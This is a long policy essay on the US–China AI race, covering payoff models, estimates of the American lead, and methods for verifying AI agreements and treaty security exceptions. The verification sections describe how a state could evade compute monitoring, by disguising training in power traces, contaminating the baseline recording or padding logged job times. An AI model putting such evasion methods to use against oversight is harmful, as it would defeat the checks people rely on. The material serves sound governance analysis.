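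*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, puts the turning point at about 9 per cent for a gain of 10 and a catastrophe of 100. This is slightly lower than in the illustrative model because, in the essay, a winner that loses control of its AI does not get the prize. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also describe the race as a problem of trust. They doubt that any realistic commitment could change states' incentives once governments believe their survival is at stake. The 90 per cent detection rate needed when the prize is very large supports their doubt.

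*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race in which one country has a lead, and a responsible leader may pause while the laggard speeds up. The model assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers, and measures the harm from losing control relative to the value of a safe win. When the winner takes everything and uncertainty about the technology is low, its formulas give the following thresholds for joining a pause the other side is keeping.

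| Position | Cost of losing control at which a state joins the pause |
|---|---|
| Both states level | 1.6 times the value of winning |
| Leader with a 73 per cent chance of winning | 0.4 times |
| Laggard with a 27 per cent chance of winning | 2.8 times |

The trailing country is harder to persuade, because being cautious means giving up its best chance of overtaking the leader. But a "pause" in this model is closer to careful development than to a halt, since one side still wins safely in the end. The leader would gain much less from a treaty that stopped everyone for decades. Roussel and colleagues also expect a pause to be harder to sustain with more countries.

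*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that fear of catastrophe will not stop a race that has already begun. If the rival is going to deploy a dangerous system anyway, a state suffers the catastrophe whether it waits or not. Because that loss is the same either way, only the prize affects its decision. In Tan's model, a greater catastrophe even widens the range of conditions in which states deploy at an expected loss. Smaller disasters would not serve as a warning either, because the winner would still take everything.

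The illustrative model gives Tan's result if a second racer adds no danger. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent whether one state races or both do. Against a racing rival, a state gets −15 by racing and −25 by holding back, and it would still race if the loss from a catastrophe were 1,000. But if the second racer raises the chance to 20 per cent, a loss of 1,000 makes racing worth −200 and holding back −160, so the state holds back even though its rival races.

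Much therefore depends on whether one country's restraint reduces the danger while its rival carries on. It probably does to some extent, because a rival under less pressure has less reason to skip safety tests. Tan also takes the rival's racing as given, though an agreement is meant to change that. Because incentives can change, Tan proposes liability for unsafe deployment and sharing the prize. If sharing cut the gain from 10 to 4 in the low-danger case, racing alone would be worth −1, and a promise to hold back could last without inspectors. But a state with a decisive lead could refuse to share.

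### The size of the American lead

The research group Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models have been seven months behind on average. Other estimates come from a test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), covered in The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*; a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, covered in NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*; and a Stanford report, covered in Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*.

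| Estimate from | Comparison | Gap | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | US and Chinese frontier models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Not given |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and leading US models | About 8 months | Widening |
| UK AI Security Institute | Chinese open-weight models and closed frontier models | 4 to 7 months | Narrowing, from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| Stanford University | Best US and Chinese models, March 2026 | 2.7 per cent | "Effectively closed" |

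The estimates conflict partly because they measure different things. Stanford's figure is a difference in performance, and a few per cent on a test can represent months of work. DeepSeek did worse in CAISI's private tests than in the company's own report. The Decoder, however, suspects CAISI of a political agenda and notes that an independent index showed a steady gap.

The latest evidence suggests a wider American lead. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published by Tom's Hardware in late November 2026, reported that the gap could grow to nine months as the United States restricts chip rentals and American companies make their models harder to copy. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on one index of general capability, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. The best estimate of the lead for now seems to be six to nine months, but the next Chinese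 release could change it.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that governments should ask instead how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. Chinese developers rely partly on their own chips, data and researchers, and partly on what they get from the United States by copying models, smuggling chips or spying. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares them to cyclists riding in the leader's slipstream, and estimates that without this help they would be 13 or 14 months behind. If American companies held back new models for six months, Chinese companies would have six months' less new material to learn from. Limits on American compute or on automated research would cost part of the lead, but probably not all of it.

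If that is right, the leader can slow down first without losing too much. In the illustrative model, a state that holds back alone loses 10 by falling behind. Suppose the United States lost only 3 by slowing down, because most of its lead survived. Even at low danger, slowing down while China raced would be worth −8 to the United States, better than −10 from a mutual race. The estimate is uncertain, though, and China might use the time to improve its own methods.

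A lead also gives the United States more time to detect cheating. If China secretly broke an agreement, the United States could take several months to find out and still not be behind. China has no such margin, because every month of undetected American cheating would leave it further behind. It would therefore need faster and more intrusive inspection than the United States, which is awkward for the Chinese government because it guards its sovereignty closely.

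American politicians rarely say how large a lead would be enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington and found that nobody had a clear answer, beyond a sense that larger was better. Without a number, a promise to slow down once the lead is safe isn't a real commitment. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) thinks that China will not accept an agreement that keeps it permanently second, and that the United States must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual agreement. This threat might make racing less attractive to China, but it would also strengthen the suspicion that American safety proposals are meant to hold China back.

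### Shares of computing power

The gap between the United States and China is much larger in hardware than in models. According to the UN panel's figures for the largest AI supercomputers, the United States has five times as much computing power as China. The figures omit smaller clusters and may understate the computing power available to Chinese companies, which can rent chips elsewhere in Asia.

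MIRI's researchers use an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability threefold each year. At that rate, a country with a fifth of the leader's computing power would reach the same capability roughly a year and a half later, all else being equal. The observed gap is about half that or less, which fits ChinaTalk's view that following the leader saves a lot of work.

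Qian argues that China's real constraint is advanced chips and memory, and that electricity is of little use without them. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which many Americans think could help it overtake them. The United States also leads in private AI investment, which reached $285.9 billion there in 2025. That is more than 20 times the disclosed Chinese figure, though Business Today notes that the Chinese figure is too low because of state funding. China could still close the hardware gap if its own chip industry succeeds, so Beijing has some reason to wait before accepting a limit based on today's shares.

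### Whether a lead would be decisive

The value of winning is the least certain number in these models. Tan assumes that the first country to build AGI would dominate all others militarily and economically, leaving the second with almost nothing. Abraham and colleagues assume that the second country also benefits, by adopting the technology once it exists. They allow that it might even do better than the first by learning from the earlier work.

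Amodei's comparison of swordsmen and marines assumed a three-year gap, but the present gap is well under a year. The American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 also gives some reason to doubt the value of a lead, since it did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading Berlin or building its own bomb. Supporters of the race can answer that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, can help design its successors. At the doubled pace that METR estimates for Anthropic, a seven-month lead contains as much progress as fourteen months used to. If AI keeps accelerating its own development, a short lead could become a large one before the laggard could respond.

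Bauschard raises a better objection, which is that we shouldn't assume the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh factories, alliances, energy and armies. A system strong enough to defeat every rival is also likely to be hard for its owner to restrain. In the models, the value of a lead and the risk of catastrophe are usually separate numbers, but they probably rise together. The countries most convinced that a lead would be decisive therefore have good reason to believe the high estimates of the risk of catastrophe too.

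States can also make falling behind less dangerous. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to prepare to withstand whatever AI brings, by building up its resilience and its defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, instead of trying to win the race or slow it. When danger is high in the illustrative model, reducing the loss from falling behind from 10 to 4 makes holding back the better choice even against a rival that races, with a payoff of −19 compared with −20 for racing. Stronger defences and a treaty therefore complement each other, and a state can build defences without waiting for others to sign a treaty.

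### How leaders' estimates of the danger have moved

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, and that this fear would make a pause more likely. They cite the scientists' open letters of 2023, opinion polls, the Bletchley Park summit and the new AI safety institutes. Their evidence about the public and researchers is better than their evidence about governments, which comes mostly from 2023 and 2024. One of their examples is Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump has since revoked.

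The heads of AI companies have been more open about the risk. Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent or more, according to *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that it is "not zero". These estimates presumably describe the current situation, in which several developers are racing. In the illustrative model, a 10 per cent risk when everyone races is the low-danger case, so someone who accepts that figure and the model's payoffs should still want inspectors. But trust should be enough, without inspectors, for someone who thinks human extinction would be far more than ten times as bad as victory would be good.

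Among the political leaders, Xi Jinping has become more explicit. He spoke of preventing loss of control in July, and the Party journal *Qiushi* went further in November. Trump has moved back and forth. In September he called safety warnings a "sick conspiracy", as quoted in Mint's *Trump, Xi Too Consumed To Save The World From AI*. That same month, fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for his meeting with Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). By November he had conceded that AI had "some bad elements". Nobody has published a probability from either president, so we can't tell which side of the threshold they are on.

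### Words and conduct

American conduct fits neither of Trump's two main claims very well. If "whoever wins AI wins", as Kumari quotes him, his decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China is hard to explain, though the tighter controls of November 2026 fit that claim better. If the danger were a hoax, his government would have little reason to agree to a channel for AI incidents or to ask companies for early access to their models.

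China's conduct is also mixed. The state newspaper *Global Times* attacked Amodei's call for an American slowdown. A country that trails by seven months and fears losing control of AI should welcome a slowdown, which would make it safer and might narrow the gap. But Amodei's plan also included tighter chip controls, so a Chinese official could reject it and still fear the technology. Xi's warnings are harder to reconcile with the lack of any official Chinese proposal to limit what the country's own developers may build.

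The companies have done somewhat more. OpenAI says it paused training of its most capable models in September, and Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access. But Anthropic released a record-setting model in November, two months after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress. Amodei can say he asked for coordination and has not received it. A company that wanted to slow down but did not trust its competitors to follow would behave this way.

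In the model, a state races if it thinks the danger is low, but also if it thinks the danger is high and expects its rival to race. Large data centres are therefore poor evidence of how dangerous a government believes AI to be. Spending on verification would be better evidence, because a state that feared both catastrophe and its rival would want a way to check compliance. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues urge the United States to develop verification technology while also extending its lead, though they are unsure whether slowing down would be worthwhile. Baker and colleagues suggest pilot programmes, which a government could begin in its own data centres before any treaty existed, though neither the United States nor China has offered to let the other inspect a data centre.

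## Checking compliance without exposing secrets

A government may keep foreign inspectors out of its data centres even when it is obeying an agreement. Inspectors who come to count chips can also learn where the country keeps them, how well it protects them and what its engineers are doing. Outsiders cannot tell a state that refuses for this reason from one that is cheating.

### Two conditions for an agreement

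*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this problem is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons. For an agreement to work, inspection must reveal enough that cheating would probably be detected, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the agreement.

In their model, one state may arm in secret and another monitors it. Let λ be the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, k its cost and G the gain from success. S is the reward that the other state gives for compliance, and τ is the chance that monitors discover a programme that has not yet succeeded. The reward ends if monitors discover the programme, and also if it succeeds, because the new weapons then become visible. In slightly simplified form, the state keeps its promise if

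[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

The faster a state can arm, the more closely others have to watch it. Suppose S is 10, G is 60 and k is 1. If a secret programme has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, monitors must be able to discover it 44 per cent of the time. This rises to 76 per cent if the chance of success is 15 per cent.

An agreement needs enough openness to detect cheating, but not so much that it dangerously reveals a country's weaknesses. If no level of openness meets both conditions, no agreement is possible. Coe and Vaynman also show that if openness carried no military risk, some agreement would always be possible, and monitoring would never have to be perfect.

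Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because Saddam Hussein believed that the United States would use those inspections to help overthrow him. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which foreign spies could count from outside. They failed to limit land and air forces, partly because Britain feared that inspectors would discover its weaknesses.

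Other motives also mattered. Saddam, for example, wanted Iran to stay unsure of what weapons he had. Since nobody can measure the minimum and maximum beforehand, the theory explains failures more easily than it predicts them. Still, it gives negotiators a useful aim, which is to find checks that reveal one fact and very little else.

### Why AI is a hard case

Coe and Vaynman expect the conflict to be worst when the limited item is small, spread over many sites, similar to civilian goods and kept near other secrets. Advanced AI meets nearly all of these conditions. The same chips can answer customers' questions and, hours later, analyse satellite images for an army. States can't simply ban the chips because, as Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception*, they want to restrain military uses of a technology without losing its civilian value.

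Model weights make inspections riskier because they are easy to copy. An inspector cannot carry a warhead out of a weapons plant, but the weights of a trillion-parameter model would fit on a portable drive. Aarne and Petrie (2025) warn in *Part III* of a series on secure AI hardware that a thief might be able to extract a powerful model by compromising a single device.

With AI, computers can do much of the checking, which is an advantage because nobody can examine a human inspector's memory the way they can examine a program. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) notes that both sides can go through a program line by line and confirm that it will report only the agreed result.

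### Chemical plants and germ laboratories

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, protects secrets through "managed access". A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a "challenge inspection" at any site. The inspected state may cover equipment, put away papers, switch off computers and restrict which rooms the inspectors enter, but it must try to answer their concerns in some other way. The inspectors can set their instruments to report only whether listed chemicals are present, so a company need not reveal what else it makes. Britain helped develop these precautions in the late 1980s by holding trial inspections at its own military sites.

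By July 2023 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. Inspectors now visit chemical plants routinely. But no member demanded a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so its boldest procedure remains untested. Syria joined in 2013 and kept part of its programme hidden. Managed access makes it easier for a state to admit inspectors to a known site, but it can't help them find sites they don't know about.

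The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors to enforce it, so the Soviet Union could hide its germ weapons programme behind Biopreparat, an agency that also made vaccines and medicines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Other governments doubted this but had no right to visit, and the Soviet Union could veto any investigation by the Security Council. Those governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected in 1989.

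Negotiators later drafted an inspection system for the convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would endanger defence and company secrets. By that argument, the draft failed both of Coe and Vaynman's conditions.

When it comes to checking compliance, AI resembles biology more than chemistry. A germ laboratory can be small, its equipment has civilian uses, and its most dangerous product can multiply from a tiny stolen sample. However, large-scale AI training needs scarce chips and a lot of electricity, and inspectors can measure both.

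### Finding the chips

Intelligence agencies can search for data centres without anyone's permission, and doing so exposes little that rivals would not have tried to learn anyway. Cooling equipment is the best clue from above. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains that a site with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or chillers that look out of place on such a small building. The equipment for 1,000 chips could belong to a hospital, and a site with 100 chips fits entirely into a 12-metre container. The paper relies on one open study, in which an image classifier found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed every one below that.

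A government that deliberately hid its chips would be harder to catch. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. How much this matters depends on the computing limit. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, 10,000 H100s would take 28 hours to reach 10²⁴ operations, the threshold for the ban in MIRI's draft treaty. They would take almost four months to reach 10²⁶, which would give spies and informers a better chance of detecting them.

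A chip register would reduce the need to search, because it would track chips from the factory to the data centre. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer it because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips. They think governments could set up a register in under a year. It would reveal missing chips and unauthorised sales, though smugglers might still divert some chips.

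The bigger gap is in chips already sold. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of the rest with further work, but around a million would remain unaccounted for.

Chips could report only a rough location, which would avoid giving rivals a list of targets. Each chip would reply to signals from several servers whose positions are known, and the time each reply takes would limit how far the chip can be from that server. Scher and Thiergart expect this method to take two to four years to develop. But a state that extracted a chip's secret key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

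### Watching a known data centre

Inspectors can confirm that the declared chips are in a building and that nobody has added others or rewired them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such inspections as ready to use, though they take a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. An operator could add or rewire chips between visits, so inspectors would probably want cameras too. Even with cameras, inspectors could not see what the chips were computing. The host would worry about what the inspectors remembered and whether they tried to recruit its staff.

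One fairly simple check is to inspect the cables between chips. When a large model is trained across many chips, they normally have to exchange enormous amounts of data, whereas answering a user in text requires very little. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest dividing a data centre into groups of perhaps 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. Inspectors and cameras could verify this without seeing any code, and the technology mostly exists. But better methods of training over slow connections would weaken the check, and the slow connections would also hinder legitimate image and video services.

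*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that would monitor all the traffic entering and leaving a data centre. For each piece of data, the gateway would send a rival a hash, a short fingerprint that does not reveal the data but changes if the data changes. The operator would keep the data, and the rival could later pick any hash and require the operator to produce the matching data inside a secure facility. A splitter in the optical fibre would let the operator see everything the gateway sent to the rival, so neither side would have to trust the other's processor.

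The gateway, so far only a design, would make it difficult to get a secretly trained model out of the building. It would not stop the training run itself, and an operator might still use the model inside. The design also assumes that nobody can bring in a hidden cable or carry out a drive.

Power use can reveal more about the work itself. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current while the chip answered prompts or sat idle, the two permitted activities. A program learned those patterns and raised an alarm at anything different. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among the permitted activities, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

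The weak point is the original recording. When Kimpson added training to it equal to about 5 per cent of the part that sets the alarm threshold, the program missed all of the best-hidden training and raised no alarm on permitted work. Inspectors would have to control the recording and keep testing the sensor by running their own training. The experiment also used one chip and a very small model, so we can infer little from it about a building full of chips.

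*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests a similar idea for a whole site, but only in simulation. Training usually alternates between computing and communicating about once a second, so power use rises and falls regularly. The method caught at least 96 per cent of training runs when the operator did not try to hide them. The best disguise concealed training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method caught at least 87 per cent of disguised runs. In small-scale tests, the disguise forced the operator to use 93 to 267 per cent more compute for the same result. A site-wide meter reveals how busy a data centre is, but not its code or weights.

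### Guarantees built into chips

Some recent AI chips support confidential computing, which keeps data secret even from the machine's owner while the chip certifies which program it ran. Harack describes a demonstration by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, in which each organisation's private data stayed hidden from the others while agreed code ran on it. He thinks the technology is good enough for commercial models, but he would not rely on it against the United States or China, because its makers did not design it to resist a great power that has physical access to the chip.

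A stronger proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, would put a small secure processor beside each AI chip, in a sealed case that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could record what the chip did or enforce agreed limits. In principle, this would detect more than any outside sensor and reveal only the answers to agreed questions.

The difficulty is trusting whoever makes the processor, since they could use a hidden back door to steal secrets or shut down a rival's data centres. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can check the full structure of an advanced chip without destroying it.

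Aarne and Petrie suggest that rivals could design the processor together and justify every choice to each other. If they could not cooperate that closely, each bloc could make its own processor to the same specification, and the device would lock whenever the two disagreed. They would also have inspectors take apart a random sample of finished devices. If a saboteur slipped in n faulty devices and inspectors tested a share p, the chance of finding at least one would be

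1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Testing one device in a thousand would give a 63 per cent chance of detecting a problem in a batch with 1,000 faulty devices. It would almost certainly miss a single faulty device, and one might be enough for someone to steal a model. None of this would apply to a hidden stockpile of older chips.

### Re-running declared work

An operator can also keep a log of everything its chips do and let a rival test samples of it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes one version, developed for companies' customers, that divides the training or use of a model into blocks. The checker recomputes a block and compares the results. A hash must match exactly, but the numbers may differ slightly because machines round them differently. If the checker allows too large a difference, an operator could hide small changes.

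Re-running can detect a false log entry but not work that the operator left out, so it has to be combined with a count of all the available chip time. It also requires the operator's code and data, which are among its most valuable secrets. Most proposals would have both sides build and guard a neutral data centre for the checking and let only the verdict leave, but no such data centre exists.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares this with other ways of proving what a computer did. Secure hardware is fast, but users must trust its maker. Cryptographic proofs don't require that trust but take a lot of computation.

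Some engineers have begun to build prototypes. The hardware firm Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is preparing a pilot that will re-run work from a rack of H200s and monitor their network traffic. Lucid Computing has a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification equipment and publishes the results, including failures. Both companies hope to supply this technology, so the published failures will be more informative than the companies' forecasts.

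### Whistleblowers

Staff can report things that no sensor would detect, such as a secret site or an order to falsify a log. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use. A programme could offer a protected channel for reporting breaches, limited to the agreement's subject so that whistleblowers do not reveal unrelated secrets. Interviews with scientists could supplement the programme.

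Pasechnik's defection shows how valuable one informed person can be. So does the case of Iraq, where inspectors discovered much of the hidden weapons work after Saddam's son-in-law defected over a family quarrel. Both cases also show how much depends on luck. A government can limit a secret project to a few loyal people and threaten their families, and AI may reduce the number of people such a project needs. False accusations are another risk, so a report should normally lead to an inspection before a penalty.

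### An example: running a model without training a new one

Suppose an American company wants to show Chinese inspectors that a data centre with 10,000 H100s is serving an existing model to customers, not training a new one. If the proposed equipment worked, the procedure might go as follows.

1. The company declares the model, gives the inspectors a hash of its weights and starts a log of every job.
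2. Inspectors count the chips, check the cables and make sure that all data passes through the gateway.
3. Inspectors record the power pattern of the declared work over several days, while making sure that nothing else is running.
4. Sensors and the gateway then operate continuously. If an alarm goes off, the company has to explain what its chips were doing.
5. The inspectors choose log entries at random, and a neutral data centre re-runs them.

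How much chip time could the company safely leave unexplained? If u is the unexplained share, N the number of chips, r the speed of each and t the time, the hidden work could amount to

u × N × r × t

At 10¹⁵ operations per second each, these chips could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. Under a limit of 10²⁴, the company would have to account for more than 96 per cent of its chip time. If a cheat could spread the work over a year, the figure would rise to 99.7 per cent. Under a limit of 10²⁶, the company would have to account for only a little over two thirds of the year's chip time. A stricter limit therefore requires much more intrusive inspection, which makes Coe and Vaynman's second condition harder to meet.

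Random checks are effective against invented log entries. If 3.9 per cent of the entries were false, re-running about 80 entries chosen at random would give a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false entry. If 0.3 per cent were false, inspectors would need to re-run about 1,000 for a similar chance. These estimates assume that the entries cover equal amounts of work and that re-running exposes every false one.

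A cleverer cheat would record real jobs but exaggerate how long they took, and train a model in the time left over. To catch this, inspectors would have to know how quickly the declared work should run. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) explains that power readings help because every operation uses energy. It reports that these readings limit hidden work much more tightly when inspectors can also re-run the declared work.

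China would learn how many chips the site had, how busy they were and how much data went in and out. It should not learn the weights, the code or what customers wrote, as long as the neutral data centre was secure. An American company might well accept that for a commercial service, but the Pentagon probably would not for a military one, so the agreement might have to exempt a fixed number of chips or allow them to be kept in places unknown to inspectors.

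The line between training and ordinary use is also hard to define. Producing trial answers for reinforcement learning looks like ordinary use, but the developer could send those answers to another site and use them to improve the weights there. Inspectors could check that the weights at the first site never changed, but they would also need a rule about where the answers could go. Even then, they could not tell whether the model was helping customers or designing its successor unless they could check what it was working on.

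### Cost and lead time

The two reports that give dates differ mainly on equipment that fits around existing chips.

| Method | Estimated lead time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Under a year | Scher and Thiergart |
| Monitoring devices outside the chip | Perhaps as little as several months | Harack and colleagues |
| Secure processor beside an existing chip | One to two years to develop, about another year to produce and install | Scher and Thiergart |
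| New functions inside AI chips | Perhaps three to five years | Scher and Thiergart |
| New functions inside AI chips | Several years | Harack and colleagues |
| Full system for rules on data centres | A few years of serious effort | Harack and colleagues |

The reports differ partly because they describe different devices. Harack and colleagues mean narrow devices, for example in network equipment, while Scher and Thiergart mean a processor in a tamper-proof case. Harack and colleagues are also more optimistic. They write that many AI agreements are verifiable today, although these are mostly agreements to share or pool resources, and they accept that rules on what data centres compute are not yet verifiable. Scher and Thiergart say that the vast majority of their methods need years of research. Baker and colleagues expect cheats to be able to get around most technical methods until researchers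 make substantial progress.

The cost is even less certain. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration gateway in a few months, but Harack and colleagues leave open what network monitoring would cost at full scale. For secure hardware, Aarne and Petrie use an illustrative figure of 5 to 10 per cent of a chip's cost. At about $31,000 for each H100, that would be $16 million to $31 million for the data centre in the example. A company that has already spent over $300 million on chips could afford this, and it is far less than an arms race would cost. The neutral data centres, the inspectors and any slowdown in computing would be extra.

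A demonstration can be quick and cheap because nobody is trying very hard to defeat it. Scher and Thiergart want verification to make cheating at least a hundred times slower for a state willing to spend billions. In Kimpson and colleagues' tests, an operator needed less than four times as much compute to hide from a power meter. Combining several methods could work much better, but only if a cheat could not defeat them all in the same way, for example by bribing the same official.

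According to Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for pacing automated AI development. The US and Chinese governments could each add a hostile test team to the pilot programmes that Baker and colleagues suggest, much as Britain practised chemical inspections on itself. Each government would learn which secrets its own inspectors had picked up by accident, and therefore how much it could safely show the other.

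## How treaties leave room for national security

Even if inspectors could keep every secret they saw, governments would still want the right to put their own security ahead of a common rule. Treaties usually grant this right in one of five ways. They can exclude security matters from the rule, let a state break it for security reasons, or let a state withdraw. They can also give members unequal duties and offer benefits in return, or let the rule expire or loosen over time. Each makes the rule easier to accept but exempts some conduct from it.

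To see how much room a treaty can leave for national security, suppose it requires every member to tell a joint office in advance about any AI training run of more than 10²⁵ operations, naming the developer, site and purpose. (The EU already requires companies to notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model passes that size.) One member of this hypothetical treaty has ten such runs a year: six for commercial models, three for models that companies and the armed forces will share, and one for the armed forces alone.

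### Exclusion from scope

The European Union's AI Act binds 27 countries but leaves most military AI to each of them. Under *Article 2*, the law does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever runs them. With the word "exclusively" in the rule, the country in the example could keep one run secret but would have to report the other nine.

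A government could still abuse an exemption for defence models by ordering a model as a defence project and releasing a commercial version later. The rule would apply once civilians used the model, but the report would arrive after training had finished.

EU lawmakers had limited room to cover national security in the AI Act because the EU's founding treaty reserves it for member states. The Act's *Recital 24* gives this as one of the reasons for the exclusion. However, *The AI Act National Security Exception*, from the Amsterdam law institute IViR, argues that the exclusion goes against earlier EU case law. It also points out that national security is hard to separate from public security, which the Act does cover. A system that searches a railway station for a terrorist suspect could reasonably count as either.

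The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its AI convention for signature in Vilnius. The convention has three exclusions. A state need not apply it to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", although these must still respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence at all. It also excludes research on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

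"Related to" is much looser than "exclusively" and would let the country keep four of its ten runs secret. The research exclusion might cover all ten, because nobody can use a model until its developer has trained it. Members still have one duty regarding research, which is to exchange information "as appropriate" about the risks they find.

Almost any government could accept a reporting rule with exclusions like these, but other states cannot see when a government uses one. If a country reports six training runs, its rivals cannot tell whether it has four secret ones or forty, and that uncertainty is much of what the rule was supposed to remove.

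### A security exception

Under a security exception, the rule covers everything, but a state may break it for a stated reason. The best-known example is Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), now part of World Trade Organization (WTO) law. It lets a state take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action concerns nuclear materials or military supplies, or if the state takes it in time of war or another "emergency in international relations" (quoted in *The Russia – Traffic in Transit Panel Report*, International Economic Law and Policy Blog, 2019).

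Governments have long disagreed about who decides whether the exception applies. When they negotiated the text in 1947, an American delegate said it contained a list of circumstances because an exception for anything a state called a security interest would "permit anything under the sun".

In 2019 a WTO panel ruled on the question for the first time. Russia had restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, and it argued that it alone could judge its security needs. The United States, which took part as an interested third country, also told the panel that it could not review the matter. The panel disagreed and applied a test with several steps:

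1. One of the listed circumstances must exist as a matter of fact. An emergency means something like armed conflict, a serious crisis or general instability around a state. Ordinary political or economic quarrels do not count.
2. The state may define its own essential security interests, but it must do so in good faith and explain them. The less the emergency resembles a war, the more specific the explanation must be.
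3. The measure must be a plausible way to protect those interests. If it is, the state alone decides whether the measure is necessary.

Russia won the case because the armed conflict in Ukraine meant it passed the panel's test, although the panel rejected its argument about who decides. The test is one possible way to recognise the "overstretching" of national security that Xi Jinping has complained about, though China itself argued in the case that states have wide discretion to define their security interests.

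The test has worked badly against a powerful state. In 2022 the United States lost four cases over its steel and aluminium tariffs. A panel rejected the argument that an oversupply of steel was an emergency in international relations (Johnson, *WTO Panel Finds Against US Section 232 Tariffs, USTR Slams Findings*). The US trade office replied that the country would "not cede decision-making over its essential security to WTO panels" and called for fundamental reform of the system (USTR, 2022). The United States kept the tariffs, and in January 2023 it said it would appeal (*United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports*, 2023). The appeals body had no judges because the United States had blocked their appointment, so the rulings could not take effect.

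The United States now wants to end such reviews. Its *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026) proposes that each member decide for itself whether an action is necessary and whether one of the listed circumstances exists. A panel would only note that the state had used the exception. The Biden administration made a similar proposal in December 2024 but stressed that a country harmed by a security measure could still seek "rebalancing", a compensating change in trade terms. The International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) asks whether the Trump administration still accepts that remedy.

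Applied to the reporting rule, the panel's test would probably let the country withhold its military run, and perhaps the three shared ones, if it explained why. The country would struggle to justify secrecy for a customer-service model. The American reading would let it withhold all ten. The United States would probably insist on its own reading before joining, while countries with little power to retaliate would want an independent judge.

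Copying Article XXI carries a more serious risk. A separate paragraph lets a state withhold "any information the disclosure of which it considers contrary to its essential security interests", without limiting this to listed circumstances. In a trade agreement this is a minor safeguard, but a reporting rule is only a duty to give information, so the same exception could let states avoid the rule entirely.

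A treaty can at least require states to record their use of a security exception. If states had to declare how many reports they were withholding, rivals could ask about the missing ones. A version of rebalancing might also discourage abuse, for example by letting other members withhold one report for each that a state withheld, but everyone would then learn less.

### Withdrawal

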